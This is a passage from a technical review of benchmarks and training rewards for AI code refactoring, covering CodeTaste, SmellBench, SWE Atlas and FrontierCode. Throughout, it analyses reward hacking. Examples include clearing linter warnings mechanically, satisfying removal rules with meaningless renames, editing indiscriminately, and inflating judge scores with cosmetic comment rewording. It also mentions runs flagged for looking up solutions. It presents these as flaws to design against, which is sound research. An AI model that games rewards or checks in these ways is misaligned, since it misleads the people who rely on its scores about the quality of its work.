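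Best-of-n has a similar weakness. Drawing more attempts led to code with fewer issues, but both Gemma models solved fewer HumanEval+ problems. Each extra attempt gives the ranker another chance to pick a program that looks clean and passes the example tests but fails the hidden ones. The same could happen in refactoring if an agent draws many attempts and keeps the tidiest one that passes an incomplete test suite.

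The maintainability scores include programs that fail their tests. A short, broken program can have few issues, so a method that lowers correctness could appear to improve maintainability.

### One win in 66

Kadam also tested 66 published techniques on Gemma 31B, chosen for their citations or the size of their reported gains. Before the comparison, Kadam checked the implementations against published results where possible, and 48 of the 52 checked came within 5%.

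Compared with a single attempt, 51 of the 66 techniques improved every measure of the quality they targeted. Compared with best-of-n at about four calls, only one technique, the self-refinement method CodeChain, was clearly better on the main measure of its target, while 22 were clearly worse and 43 were within the margin of error. Chance alone would produce about two clearly better results in 66 comparisons, so this is weak evidence that CodeChain beats best-of-n.

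The comparison was somewhat unfair to the 15 techniques aimed at readability and maintainability. It measured them mainly by Pylint score, and best-of-n chose its output partly by Pylint findings. The results show that these techniques are a poor way to improve the Pylint score, but that score would not reflect a design improvement that didn't reduce Pylint findings.

The number of calls per task also varied. Most of the trained models used one, so Kadam also compared the training techniques with best-of-2. Three of the ten techniques improved every measure of their target relative to best-of-2, while none did relative to the four-call baseline.

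### What complexity scores and linter counts measure

The held-out measures also have problems, and complexity in particular is hard to separate from length. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C and had three models rewrite each one from its description. They checked whether complexity scores were related to the number of defects that static analyzers reported.

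In the human-written Java code, cyclomatic complexity had a correlation of about 0.49 with the number of reported defects, which fell to 0.13 after controlling for code length. For the Maintainability Index, the correlation went from −0.51 to −0.01. Length explained most of the relationship because longer code has more places for an analyzer to find something. The weak remaining correlation for cyclomatic complexity is surprising because the most common Java finding in human code was a warning about cyclomatic complexity itself, which should have strengthened the link.

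This still compares one proxy with another, since Improta and colleagues didn't measure how much work it took to maintain the code. Research on human-written code has looked at maintenance more directly, with conflicting results. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) cites studies in which other metrics added no information about maintenance beyond what size already provided. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) cites others that found this problem mainly in scores for whole files or classes, and found that cyclomatic complexity does help predict maintenance problems in individual methods. A reward could therefore use method-level scores, but an agent can lower them by splitting a method mechanically, as in the shipping example.

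The Maintainability Index can also rise because code does less. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones and scored 7 to 10 points higher on average. Improta and colleagues think the models often left out error handling, edge cases and parameter checks.

One metric can improve while another worsens for the same code. *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of generating solutions to programming-contest problems. When GPT-4o-mini worked within MapCoder, a multi-agent system, the average Maintainability Index rose from 57.8 to 66.1 (higher is better), but average cyclomatic complexity also rose, from 6.06 to 7.32 (lower is better).

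The index formula explains this. Cutting the number of lines by 10% adds about 1.7 points (−16.2 × ln 0.9), while each extra decision subtracts 0.23. So if Halstead volume doesn't change, a 10% cut in length outweighs seven extra decisions.

Cognitive complexity has better support. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) combined about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code from ten studies. People took longer to understand code with higher scores and rated it as harder to understand. Results were mixed for how correctly they understood it and for physiological measures such as brain activity.

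That makes cognitive complexity a reasonable held-out measure of how hard code is to read, but not of how hard it is to change. The studies also compared different pieces of code, most of which nobody had edited to lower the score, so they don't show whether editing code to lower its score makes it easier to read.

Linter counts depend heavily on which rules are switched on. In Improta and colleagues' Python data, human-written code had 429,247 findings, and 202,259 of them came from a single Pylint rule. In Python, a leading underscore in an attribute's name marks it as internal to its class, and the rule flags code that uses such an attribute from outside the class. Developers of large projects often do this on purpose. An agent could clear all of these warnings by removing the underscores from the names, without changing how the classes depend on each other.

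### When fewer findings are worth having

Other evidence supports issue counts. Kadam rated 440 of the programs for readability and maintainability, and the ratings had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of issues. Programs with fewer issues tended to look better to a human reader.

This is compatible with the disappointing results for the feedback loop. A capable model tends to write well-organized code that also has few findings, so the number of findings is informative when nothing has been done to lower it. Across 13 models, those that solved more contest problems also had far fewer issues per 1,000 lines (a correlation of −0.96). Once a loop or a reward targets the findings, the count can fall while the organization of the code stays the same. The correlation among the loop's own programs would better indicate whether the count remains useful when it is targeted.

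The human ratings don't show clearly how much the methods helped. Every method scored within 0.19 points of best-of-n, but the margin of error was about 0.26. The feedback loop, for example, scored 0.14 points below best-of-n, so it could have been slightly better or noticeably worse. The raters also agreed only moderately with each other, and all of them work at Kadam's company, Cerby.

In any case, a difference is hard to see in small programs. Best-of-4 left between 0.47 and 0.90 maintainability issues per program, depending on the model. If the loop's programs were about as long as these, halving the issues removed fewer than one issue per two programs. A rater judging a whole program could reasonably give it the same score with or without one unused variable.

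Those small problems accumulate in a large project. An unused variable can mislead a reader, and code that opens a file without specifying the text encoding can fail on another computer. Many teams also block changes that introduce new analyzer findings, so code without them saves somebody a round of corrections. Kadam recommends analyzer loops and fine-tuning for teams that already use these analyzers to decide which code to accept.

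The evidence here is stronger for training than for the feedback loop. GRPO removed about a third of the issues that best-of-4 left, and the held-out measures of quality showed no clear loss, although Gemma 31B did worse on HumanEval+. For refactoring, that would justify giving analyzer findings a small part of the reward, behind a strict test gate, but not treating them as a measure of design, because a model can remove a third of the findings without deciding which functions belong together.

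## Scoring against what human developers chose: CodeTaste

Deciding which functions belong together is a design choice, and commits in open-source projects record many such choices. CodeTaste, a benchmark that Thillen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives an agent a high score if its refactoring makes the same kinds of changes that developers made in those commits.

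The 100 tasks come from 87 repositories in six languages. On average, the developers changed 91.5 files and 2,605 lines per task, compared with 11.5 source files and 262 lines in SWE-Bench ProMax. A few very large commits raise the averages, but the median task still changes 73 files and 1,515 lines.

To find these commits, the team searched for ones that changed at least 45 files and had messages containing words such as "deduplicate" or "reorganize" but not words such as "fix" or "lint". It filtered out highly repetitive changes, which are mostly search-and-replace, by checking how well each one compressed. Language models then scored the remaining commits for signs that they preserved behavior and did nothing besides refactoring.

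Each task comes in two forms. In the instructed track, the agent gets a detailed description of the refactoring. A model wrote these descriptions from the commit and its pull request, and they average nearly 2,000 characters. These tasks resemble those in SWE-Refactor and RefactorBench. In the open track, the agent gets only a focus area, such as "Improve internal organization and naming", and has to decide what to do. These prompts average 38 characters, and the team checked by hand that none of them revealed the answer.

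### Turning a commit into rules

CodeTaste checks the structure of an agent's code with rules for OpenGrep, a static analyzer that searches code for patterns. An additive rule describes a pattern the refactoring should introduce, and a reductive rule describes one it should remove. For example, the developers of Amazon's AWS command-line tool replaced the third-party package `mock` with its equivalent in Python's standard library. A reductive rule for this task could look for the old import statement, and an additive rule could look for the new one.

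OpenGrep can also follow a value through a file:

```javascript
const themeColors = theme.colors;
const primaryColor = themeColors.primary;
```

A rule for any property of `theme.colors` matches the second line because OpenGrep treats `themeColors` as the same object. So an agent can't avoid a match just by giving the object another name, at least within one file.

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules. It could read the task description and search the old code, but it couldn't see the developers' new code, which reduced the risk that it would simply copy their edits into rules. Each time it proposed a rule, a program ran the rule on both versions of the repository and accepted it only if the number of matches fit this pattern:

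| | Matches before the human commit | Matches after the human commit |
|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | none | at least one |
| Reductive rule | at least one | none |

The agent then saw the two counts and could revise a rejected rule. If a proposed rule almost worked but had a few stray matches, the agent also saw one of them so it could write an exception. The program rejected near-duplicates of rules it had already accepted.

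This validation guarantees that the developers' version satisfies every rule, but a rule may still require something arbitrary, such as a class with one particular name. The team therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro flag additive rules of this kind and removed them. A human expert then checked a sample of 30 rules. Gemini had kept 19 of them, and the expert considered 5 of those too restrictive. If that sample is typical, about a quarter of the remaining additive rules penalize reasonable alternatives.

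Before this filtering, the benchmark had 93 rules per task, 63 of them reductive. Thillen and colleagues now report an average of 81. The filter applied only to additive rules, so about 63 of the 81, or 78%, probably still reward removing something.

### From rules to a score

The test gate compares the agent's version with the old code and the developers' version. The team ran the tests five times on each of those two, and recorded the lowest number of passing tests, p, and the highest number of failing tests, f. Then

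Pass = 1 if at least p tests pass and at most f fail, otherwise 0

This allows for some flakiness in the tests, but because it only counts the tests, an attempt that breaks one test can still be accepted if it fixes another.

The instruction-following rate, or IFR, is the share of rules that the agent's version satisfies:

IFR = (additive rules that match + reductive rules that don't match) / all rules

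The final score, called alignment, multiplies the two:

alignment = Pass × IFR

Suppose a task has 18 additive and 63 reductive rules. If an attempt introduces 9 of the desired patterns and eliminates 42 of the undesired ones, its IFR is 51/81, or 0.63. Its alignment is also 0.63 if it passes the tests, and 0 if it doesn't.

An unchanged program always scores 0. It passes the tests, but by construction it contains none of the additive patterns and all of the reductive ones, so its IFR is 0. CodeTaste therefore doesn't reward an agent for leaving the code unchanged, whereas a reward based only on tests would.

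Each rule is all-or-nothing. This makes additive rules, which need only one match anywhere in the repository, much easier to satisfy than reductive rules, which fail if even one match remains. An agent that replaces an old import in 177 of 178 files gets no credit from the rule against that import.

### Carrying out a detailed instruction

On the instructed track, GPT-5.2 was far ahead of the other models.

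| Instructed track | Passes the tests | IFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 89.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 47.0% | 70.4% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 67.0% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49.0% | 62.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 30.0% | 36.4% | 10.7% |

Test failures explain most of the alignment gap between GPT-5.2 and Sonnet. Dividing alignment by the pass rate gives the average IFR of the attempts that passed, about 92% for GPT-5.2 and 75% for Sonnet. If Sonnet had passed the tests as often as GPT-5.2 and kept its 75% IFR, its alignment would have been about 57%. If it had matched GPT-5.2's 92% IFR but kept its own pass rate, its alignment would have been only 39%.

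The case studies suggest why Sonnet broke more code. In one task, the developers of Mockito, a Java testing library, had split a large package into five smaller ones and renamed several core classes. Sonnet satisfied 99% of the rules, but it did much of the work by running `sed`, a command that replaces text, on every Java file in the test directory. This left the code inconsistent and broke the build, so Sonnet's almost perfect IFR did not count. GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, satisfied every rule and produced a working build.

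GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often than Sonnet, so more frequent testing doesn't seem to explain the difference between them. GPT-5.2 cost more, at $5.17 per task compared with $3.46 for Sonnet. It also reached the $11 spending limit on 14 tasks, so a larger budget might have raised its score.

### Choosing what to refactor

Agents could approach the open track in three modes. In direct mode, the agent starts editing right away. In plan mode, it explores the code and writes a concrete plan, which a fresh run then carries out. In the third mode, the agent writes five different plans, and a model judge that has read the full description of the developers' refactoring picks the one closest to it.

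| Alignment on the open track | Direct | With a plan | Judge picks from five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.2 loses nearly all of its lead in direct mode. It scored twice as high as Codex Mini, Sonnet and MiniMax on the instructed track, but in direct mode all four score between 6% and 8%, with margins of error of about four points. Being able to carry out a large refactoring apparently doesn't make a model able to pick the one the developers picked.

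Broken tests aren't the main reason for these low scores. In direct mode, GPT-5.2 passed the tests 87% of the time, but its IFR was only 10.6%. It passed more often than with detailed instructions, probably because it changed only about a third as many lines. With a plan, it edited over 2.5 times as many lines as in direct mode and still passed 87% of the time. The other four models passed less often with a plan, so their more ambitious edits also broke more.

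The 20.6% depends on a judge that knows the answer, so no one could get that score in practice. It shows that GPT-5.2 sometimes proposes a refactoring close to the developers' but doesn't rank it first. For Sonnet, choosing among five plans didn't help. To check whether the judge was at fault, Thillen and colleagues added Sonnet's single plan from plan mode to the five and had the judge choose again. The estimated IFR rose from 17.3% to 21.7%, about the same as with the single plan alone, which suggests that Sonnet's plans got worse when it had to write five different ones.

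Sonnet 4.5 wrote the task descriptions and the rules, and it also served as the judge. The scores show no sign that this gave it an advantage.

Thillen and colleagues' leaderboard still listed only these five models on November 21, 2026. All five date from early 2026 or before, and newer models would probably do better on the instructed track. It is unclear whether newer models are also better at choosing refactorings.

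### What the agents did instead

In the open-track version of the Mockito task, the agents had to improve "internal organization and naming". Working directly, Sonnet and GPT-5.2 both fixed typos in some class names and tidied a few other names, but neither moved any class to another package. GPT-5.2 satisfied none of the rules, and Sonnet satisfied about 1% by accident.

For the AWS tool, the prompt was to update the test mocking dependencies. GPT-5.2 wrote a compatibility shim, a small file that makes the old import statement load the standard library's version. It left the old imports in all 178 test files that the developers had updated, and its attempt satisfied 3.1% of the rules. A shim can be a sensible temporary measure, but anyone reading those tests would still think the tests used the third-party package.

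Some attempts changed a different part of the system. Bytebase's developers had standardized the names of page routes in the database management tool's web interface, but the prompt said only "Refactor routing system". Sonnet reorganized the routing code on the server, GPT-5.2 removed an outdated method from the web interface's router, and both scored 0.

The agents did best where the prompt pointed to a single obvious change. The task for gqlgen, a Go library, was to modernize type declarations, and the developers had replaced `interface{}` with `any`, a newer and shorter name for the same type. Working directly, GPT-5.2 satisfied every rule and Sonnet satisfied 93.3% of them. This replacement makes the code slightly more pleasant to read but hardly affects how difficult the next change will be. An agent could therefore score perfectly on this task while barely improving maintainability,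 and score 0 on the Bytebase task with a refactoring that might have been useful.

### One answer among several

A low score on the open track can mean that the agent chose a bad refactoring or a reasonable one that the human developers didn't choose. The Bytebase prompt doesn't mention the web interface, so an experienced developer could easily have started with the server too. Thillen and colleagues acknowledge they can't predict how high human alignment could realistically be. Without scores from developers who received the same 38-character prompts, it's hard to know how bad 7.9% is.

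The rules are also strict about details. Sonnet updated 144 of the 178 test files in the AWS task but satisfied only 15.6% of the rules, partly because it left the other 34 files unchanged. It also imported the standard library's module directly in each file, while the project's convention is to import it through a shared test module. The team itself calls this penalty "a bit harsh". On Mockito, with the judge choosing the plan, GPT-5.2 moved the code into all five of the developers' new packages and updated more than 60 files, but it scored 22.5% because it made none of the renames.

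Names that agents couldn't have guessed explain only part of their failures. Reductive rules only require old patterns to disappear, yet GPT-5.2 satisfied just 26.7% of them when the judge picked its plan, compared with 17.8% of the additive rules. Most of the time, it left in place the code that the developers had decided to replace.

Models and people also picked different refactorings in another study, cited by Thillen and colleagues. Human experts selected 180 refactoring opportunities in Java files, and ChatGPT identified 28 of them. That study used an older chatbot and has the same weakness of treating one group's selection as the answer. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can divide a large finished patch into sensible commits, also faces this problem. It uses the developers' own history as a reference, not as the only correct division.

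Developers often refactor for reasons that aren't in the code. Silva and colleagues found that changing requirements were a much more common motive than code smells. In one case, a developer extracted a method because a server that supplied programming courses had started splitting its replies into pages. An agent couldn't have learned about that change from the old code. CodeTaste's open track withholds this kind of information, so it partly measures how well an agent can guess a project's plans.

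### Whether human refactorings improve the code

Agreement with developers is a good quality signal only if the developers' refactorings made the code easier to maintain. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Code Duplication-aware Refactoring Practices* (AlOmar, 2025) reviews two decades of research on whether they do, and the results are mixed. In one study, refactorings removed code smells in only 7% of cases. In another study, of 25 projects, 2.24% of refactorings removed smells and 2.66% introduced new ones.

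AlOmar also examined more than 300 commits whose messages mention removing duplicated code. Some metrics improved after these commits and others got worse, even though the developers had a clear purpose. As with the agents' renames in open-source projects, the metrics may not measure all of the benefit.

A few studies measured maintenance more directly. In one that AlOmar reviews, customers reported fewer defects after a refactoring, and changes took less effort. Another timed how long people took to remove defects planted in the code and found no clear benefit from refactoring. Silva and colleagues cite a study at Microsoft in which modules refactored by a dedicated team had fewer dependencies on each other and fewer defects after release.

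CodeTaste's large, deliberate refactorings are closer to the Microsoft project than to the small edits that make up most of the smell studies. One of the studies in AlOmar's review found that single refactorings could lower measured quality, while groups of them could significantly improve it. This makes CodeTaste's commits more credible targets than randomly chosen ones. But the benchmark has no data on what happened after each commit, so it can't show whether a reorganization saved the developers years of trouble or they later regretted it.

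### Training on agreement with human commits

Thillen and colleagues propose CodeTaste as a possible preference signal for training agents, but they haven't trained a model with it. Others have rewarded models for matching human patches in bug fixing. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes a reward that compares the text of the model's patch with the developers' patch, without running any tests. The reward is a similarity between 0 and 1, or −1 if the output has the wrong format.

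Text similarity is a crude measure of agreement. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model became better at repairing code when the reward compared its patch with the reference patch by meaning rather than by text. Training on text similarity gave better results when the researchers set every score below 0.5 to zero, because low scores were unreliable. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a reward for similarity to a reference solution on models that write new code, with inconsistent results. One model's score rose from 65.2% to 68.9% on HumanEval but fell from 13.4% to 7.1% on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of problems.

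CodeTaste's rules should be a better training signal than text similarity, because two different patches can satisfy the same rule, and both must also pass the tests. What a model would learn from the rules depends on the track.

With detailed instructions, the reward would mainly teach thoroughness. Because one leftover match violates a reductive rule, the reward would strongly push a model to find every file that needs the change, which the agents in SWE-Bench ProMax often failed to do. The test gate would discourage blanket replacements like Sonnet's. Scores on this track also vary enough to learn from, but training would be expensive. At GPT-5.2's average cost, 16 attempts at one task would come to about $83.

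The open track is the one that could teach judgment, but its scores would be hard to train on. If all 16 attempts at a task like Bytebase's score 0, a group-based method such as GRPO gets no training signal from them. Training on plans might work better. A judge given the developers' refactoring could compare two plans, and DPO could then make the one closer to that refactoring more likely, without either plan being carried out. The preferences of CodeTaste's judge would be noisy, though. In the cases where the team could check its choice between two plans, the judge picked the one with the higher IFR 71% of the time.

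Even with a perfect judge, the model would learn what maintainers of popular open-source projects tend to change. That would include valuable habits, such as splitting up overgrown packages, and fashions, such as replacing `interface{}`, with no difference in how the two are rewarded.

The large share of reductive rules also leaves room for reward hacking. In the example with 81 rules, an attempt that removes every old pattern but introduces none of the new ones scores 63/81, or 0.78, as long as the tests pass. Mockito's developers renamed the class `VerifyingMode` to `OngoingVerifyingMode`. Renaming it to `Mode2` would also satisfy a rule against the old name, but it would make the code harder to read.

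Unrelated edits don't lower the score either, unless they break a test. On the open track, a model that isn't told which patterns count could raise its expected score by changing as much as possible. CodeTaste measures precision, the share of changed lines that match a rule, but doesn't include it in the alignment score. GPT-5.2's precision was 48.4% with detailed instructions, almost the same as the developers' 48.5%, and between 15% and 20% on the open track. Adding precision to the reward would discourage indiscriminate editing, but it would also penalize useful changes that no rule covers, which make up about half of the developers' own changes.

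Like Palit and Sharma's training data, CodeTaste has no examples where the right decision is to leave the code alone. Every task comes from a commit that changed dozens of files, so a model trained only on these tasks might respond to any vague request with a major reorganization. Training would need to include requests where a small edit or none is best, but commit histories rarely record refactorings that developers considered and rejected.

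Developers know some things about their project that agents don't, such as the AWS tool's convention for imports, and this knowledge may not be worth training into a general model. *Learning to Commit* (2026) describes an agent that learns it from the repository instead. The agent attempts past changes by the developers, compares its versions with theirs, and writes down the conventions and design constraints it missed. It then consults these notes when making new changes to the project. The evaluation relies partly on a model judge to decide whether the results fit the project, and the researchers caution that such judges can be biased or inaccurate.

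## Asking a model to judge the refactoring: SmellBench, SWE Atlas and FrontierCode

A model judge can give credit for a good refactoring even if no developer has made it, which CodeTaste's rules can't do. The judge scores the change against a rubric, a written list of what to look for. Under some rubrics the judge gives a general opinion, and under others it checks specific facts. This affects how easily an agent can raise its score with superficial changes.

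### Removing a smell that a model planted

SmellBench, from June 2026, starts with clean code from popular Python projects such as pandas and Click. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, adds a code smell without breaking the project's tests, and the agent under test has to remove it. The original human-written code serves as the reference solution, and the task includes no bug fixes or new features.

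The benchmark has one case for each combination of seven smells, seven projects, three levels of difficulty and two kinds of instruction, or 294 in total. The smells include dead code, which nothing uses; feature envy, where a method works mostly with another class's data; and shotgun surgery, where a single conceptual change requires edits in many places. The shorter instructions give only the smell and the file, while the longer ones also name the class or method.

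The judge reads only a description of the smell, the agent's diff (the lines added and removed), and an analysis that a model wrote earlier from the diff that planted the smell. The analysis explains which planted changes matter most and what would distinguish a thorough fix from a superficial one. It is meant to make different judges agree more often, but it may also bias the judge towards solutions that simply reverse the planted changes over other good designs.

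The judge gives four marks from 0 to 10:

- code quality, meaning readability and style
- structural soundness, such as a sensible division of responsibilities
- cross-file coordination
- smell elimination

For smell elimination, an unchanged program should get 0 or 1. A 4 or 5 means the agent fixed only the most obvious location, and a 6 or 7 means it fixed the core of the smell but left related code behind, such as an unused helper.

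The benchmark reports test results and judge scores separately. It also reports localization, which is how often the agent picked the right class or method. The table shows some of the results, with the judge scores converted to a 100-point scale.

| | Passes tests | Localization | Code quality | Structure | Cross-file | Smell elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human code | 100% | 100% | 95.9 | 96.3 | 98.8 | 96.6 |
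| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Qwen Code | 93.9% | 88.8% | 69.3 | 64.1 | 51.4 | 50.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands | 91.2% | 84.0% | 67.8 | 61.4 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenHands | 92.9% | 77.2% | 61.5 | 54.2 | 43.2 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in Qwen Code | 92.2% | 74.8% | 56.3 | 48.7 | 32.4 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenHands | 52.7% | 66.7% | 40.4 | 35.9 | 23.2 | 23.3 |

The best smell-elimination score, 50.34, is an average mark of about 5 out of 10, not the percentage of smells removed. Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini, both run in Qwen Code, were less than two percentage points apart on tests but almost 18 points apart on smell elimination, so the judge detected a difference that tests would have missed. All the models are from 2025. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes, which caused many of the failures.

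Agents did worst on shotgun surgery. These cases involved 5.7 files on average, but Sonnet edited only 2.7. On hard cases, the longer instruction, which told the agent exactly where to look, raised localization from 67% to 80%, but the average judge score stayed at around 35.

Using the average of the four marks as a reward would count nearly the same thing twice. Cross-file coordination and smell elimination both penalize leftover helpers and imports, and they never differ by more than 1.2 points across the 12 combinations of agent and model. Code quality was also the highest mark in every combination, 12 to 24 points above smell elimination. Since an attempt with marks of 9, 7, 2 and 2 has the same average as one with four 5s, an agent could earn a decent reward by tidying the code around a smell it hardly touched. Rewarding only the smell-elimination mark, and only when the tests pass,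 would prevent that.

There is little evidence about how reliable this judge is. The paper doesn't name the judge model or compare its scores with human ratings. The judge gave the original code 96 to 99 points out of 100, so it can identify a complete repair, at least when it is given an analysis of what was planted. A training reward would mostly have to rank partial repairs, which is harder.

The method is useful for training mainly because it can supply many tasks. Planting one smell takes around 2 million tokens, most of them cheap cached ones, and requires no commit history. But SmellBench warns that the planted smells resemble one another, so a model trained on them might learn to recognize the smells Claude plants and overlook the ones people write.

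### A checklist of facts

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, use a checklist in place of marks out of ten. Their benchmark includes 70 refactoring tasks from open-source projects, and software engineers wrote an average of 17.4 checks for each. One task comes from the email service SimpleLogin. The agent has to move the code that deletes a custom domain out of a web controller and into a utility function. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* page lists some of the checks for this task:

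- The function `delete_custom_domain` exists in a particular file, and the controller calls it.
- The function marks the domain as pending deletion and schedules the deletion job.
- The controller no longer has the four imports that it doesn't need.
- The agent hasn't removed the feature altogether or changed the job's parameters.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reads the task, the agent's diff and a single check, then answers yes or no with a reason. Its instructions tell it not to form its own opinion of the refactoring. The result is

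resolved = T × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ

T is 1 if the agent broke no relevant test, passed any new tests for the interface and didn't change the test files. Each r is 1 if the attempt satisfies a mandatory check, and the checks are unweighted. Documentation checks are optional and don't affect the result. An unchanged program gets 0, as does an otherwise excellent refactoring that leaves behind one import on the list.

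A score of zero is harsh for a single import, but the cleanup checks catch a problem that tests can't. If an agent copies a function into a shared module and doesn't delete the original, the program still works, but the next person to change the function has to find both copies. Scale AI describes this as a common failure. In a task from the load-testing tool k6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the requested method but left the two old ones in place, along with the data fields it was supposed to delete.

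With tests alone, every model in the comparison would have succeeded on 60% to 80% of the tasks. Only about 55% of the best model's attempts passed all the mandatory checks, and under 35% of the weaker models' attempts did. These are the leading scores for tests and checks together as of June 2026:

| Model | Agent | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 48.6% |
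| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 33.8% |

The margins of error are almost seven points, and Scale AI ranks the top six as tied for first. On a sample of 30 tasks, scores rose from under 20% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 45% with Opus 4.7, released eight months later, so models newer than those in the table may well score higher.

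A checklist can be too closely tied to one solution, as some of CodeTaste's rules are. The SimpleLogin request, for example, mentions only "a dedicated utility function", but the rubric checks for one particular name and file. However, about 64% of the tasks specify the interface the new code must have. Reviewers also removed checks that at least two of three experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

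The successful attempts suggest that different code can pass the remaining checks. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the lines that agents added with those in the reference solutions. On average, 51% of the distinct lines found in either version appeared in both for Claude Opus 4.6, and 35% for GPT-5.4. As in RefactorBench and SWE-Refactor, though, someone other than the agent has already chosen the design. The checks would reward the single lookup table in the shipping example only if an engineer had asked for one.

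### How often the judge agrees with people

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the judge. People and three models graded the same 200 checks, and the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Opus 4.5 scored 0.88, GPT-5 scored 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.78. If half of the answers were yes, a kappa of 0.88 would mean the judge and the human graders agreed about 94% of the time.

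That agreement is high, but the 200 checks also cover the benchmark's other two kinds of task, writing tests and answering questions about code, so agreement on refactoring alone could be higher or lower. In another experiment, Opus 4.5 graded the answers to 30 questions five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the checks. This consistency makes a reward less noisy, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

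Small error rates matter when a task has many mandatory checks. If there are 15 and the judge has a 2% chance of wrongly failing each one, independently of the others, it would reject about 26% of flawless refactorings (1 − 0.98¹⁵). Using the share of satisfied checks as the reward would reduce the effect of these errors, but an agent could then skip the hardest check and lose little reward.

Agreement on the checks also doesn't show that they predict maintainability well. A person and a model can easily agree that an agent removed four imports. Whether the new function is in a sensible place matters more, and the engineer already decided that when writing the rubric.

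### Criteria that block a merge

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, attaches different consequences to different criteria. It covers coding work in general, and its latest version includes security patches and performance improvements, so its scores don't measure refactoring specifically. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

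The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, which a change must pass for them to merge it. An attempt that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the fraction of the total weight that belongs to the criteria it passes. Tests and other programs check what they can, and a model judges criteria such as readability and adherence to the project's conventions.

One blocker anticipates a specific future change. The task, from a C++ project, is to send all warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error stream:

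```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The output is the same as if all the lines had gone through `LOG_WARNING()`, so a test of the output would pass either way. But if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. Writing this criterion took a maintainer who knew the project. It is closer to Fowler's definition of refactoring than a complexity score is, because it identifies a change that the code would make harder.

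FrontierCode also sets limits on the scope of a change, such as which files it may touch and how many lines it may add. This discourages the indiscriminate editing that CodeTaste's score allows. A large refactoring would need much looser limits, which would catch less.

Before releasing a task, its author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, and Devin looks for other ways to trick the rubric. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the rubric is too rigid. Many reward designs would benefit from this procedure, though one author and one agent can try far fewer exploits than a model can during training.

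Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. On version 1.1, the same models scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6%. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page notes that runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as looking up the solution, also score zero in that version.

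In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers found overlooked edge cases. This is a reason to be careful about treating merged commits as correct.

### Small biases grow during training

The best-documented bias in model judges concerns length. Kadam cites Singhal and colleagues, who found that much of the apparent improvement from training with human feedback came from longer responses, because the reward models favored them. Kadam also cites evidence that length distorts model judges' verdicts, which could affect their readability scores. Analyzer totals, by contrast, tend to favor shorter code.

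A judge that slightly overrates cosmetic edits, such as polished comments, does limited harm in an evaluation, because a much better refactoring should still score higher. But training on its scores pushes the model towards whatever the judge overrates, especially edits that are easy to make and never break a test.

Take some code that a judge rates at 0.60. A real restructuring would raise the rating to 0.80 but breaks the tests 30% of the time. Rewording the comments raises it to 0.65 without making the code any easier to change. With a test gate, the average rewards are:

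| What the agent does | Rating if the tests pass | Chance of passing | Average reward for the rating | Average reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 100% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Rewords the comments | 0.65 | 100% | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Restructures the code | 0.80 | 70% | 0.56 | 0.14 |

A reader who compares the ratings of finished refactorings would correctly prefer the restructured code. But if the reward is the rating itself, rewording comments gets the highest reward and restructuring gets the lowest. Rewarding only the improvement over the original, as SWE-NFI's score does, gives restructuring the highest reward of the three but doesn't remove the bias. An agent that restructures the code and also rewords the comments gets an average of 0.175, so training would still encourage the useless edits alongside the useful ones.

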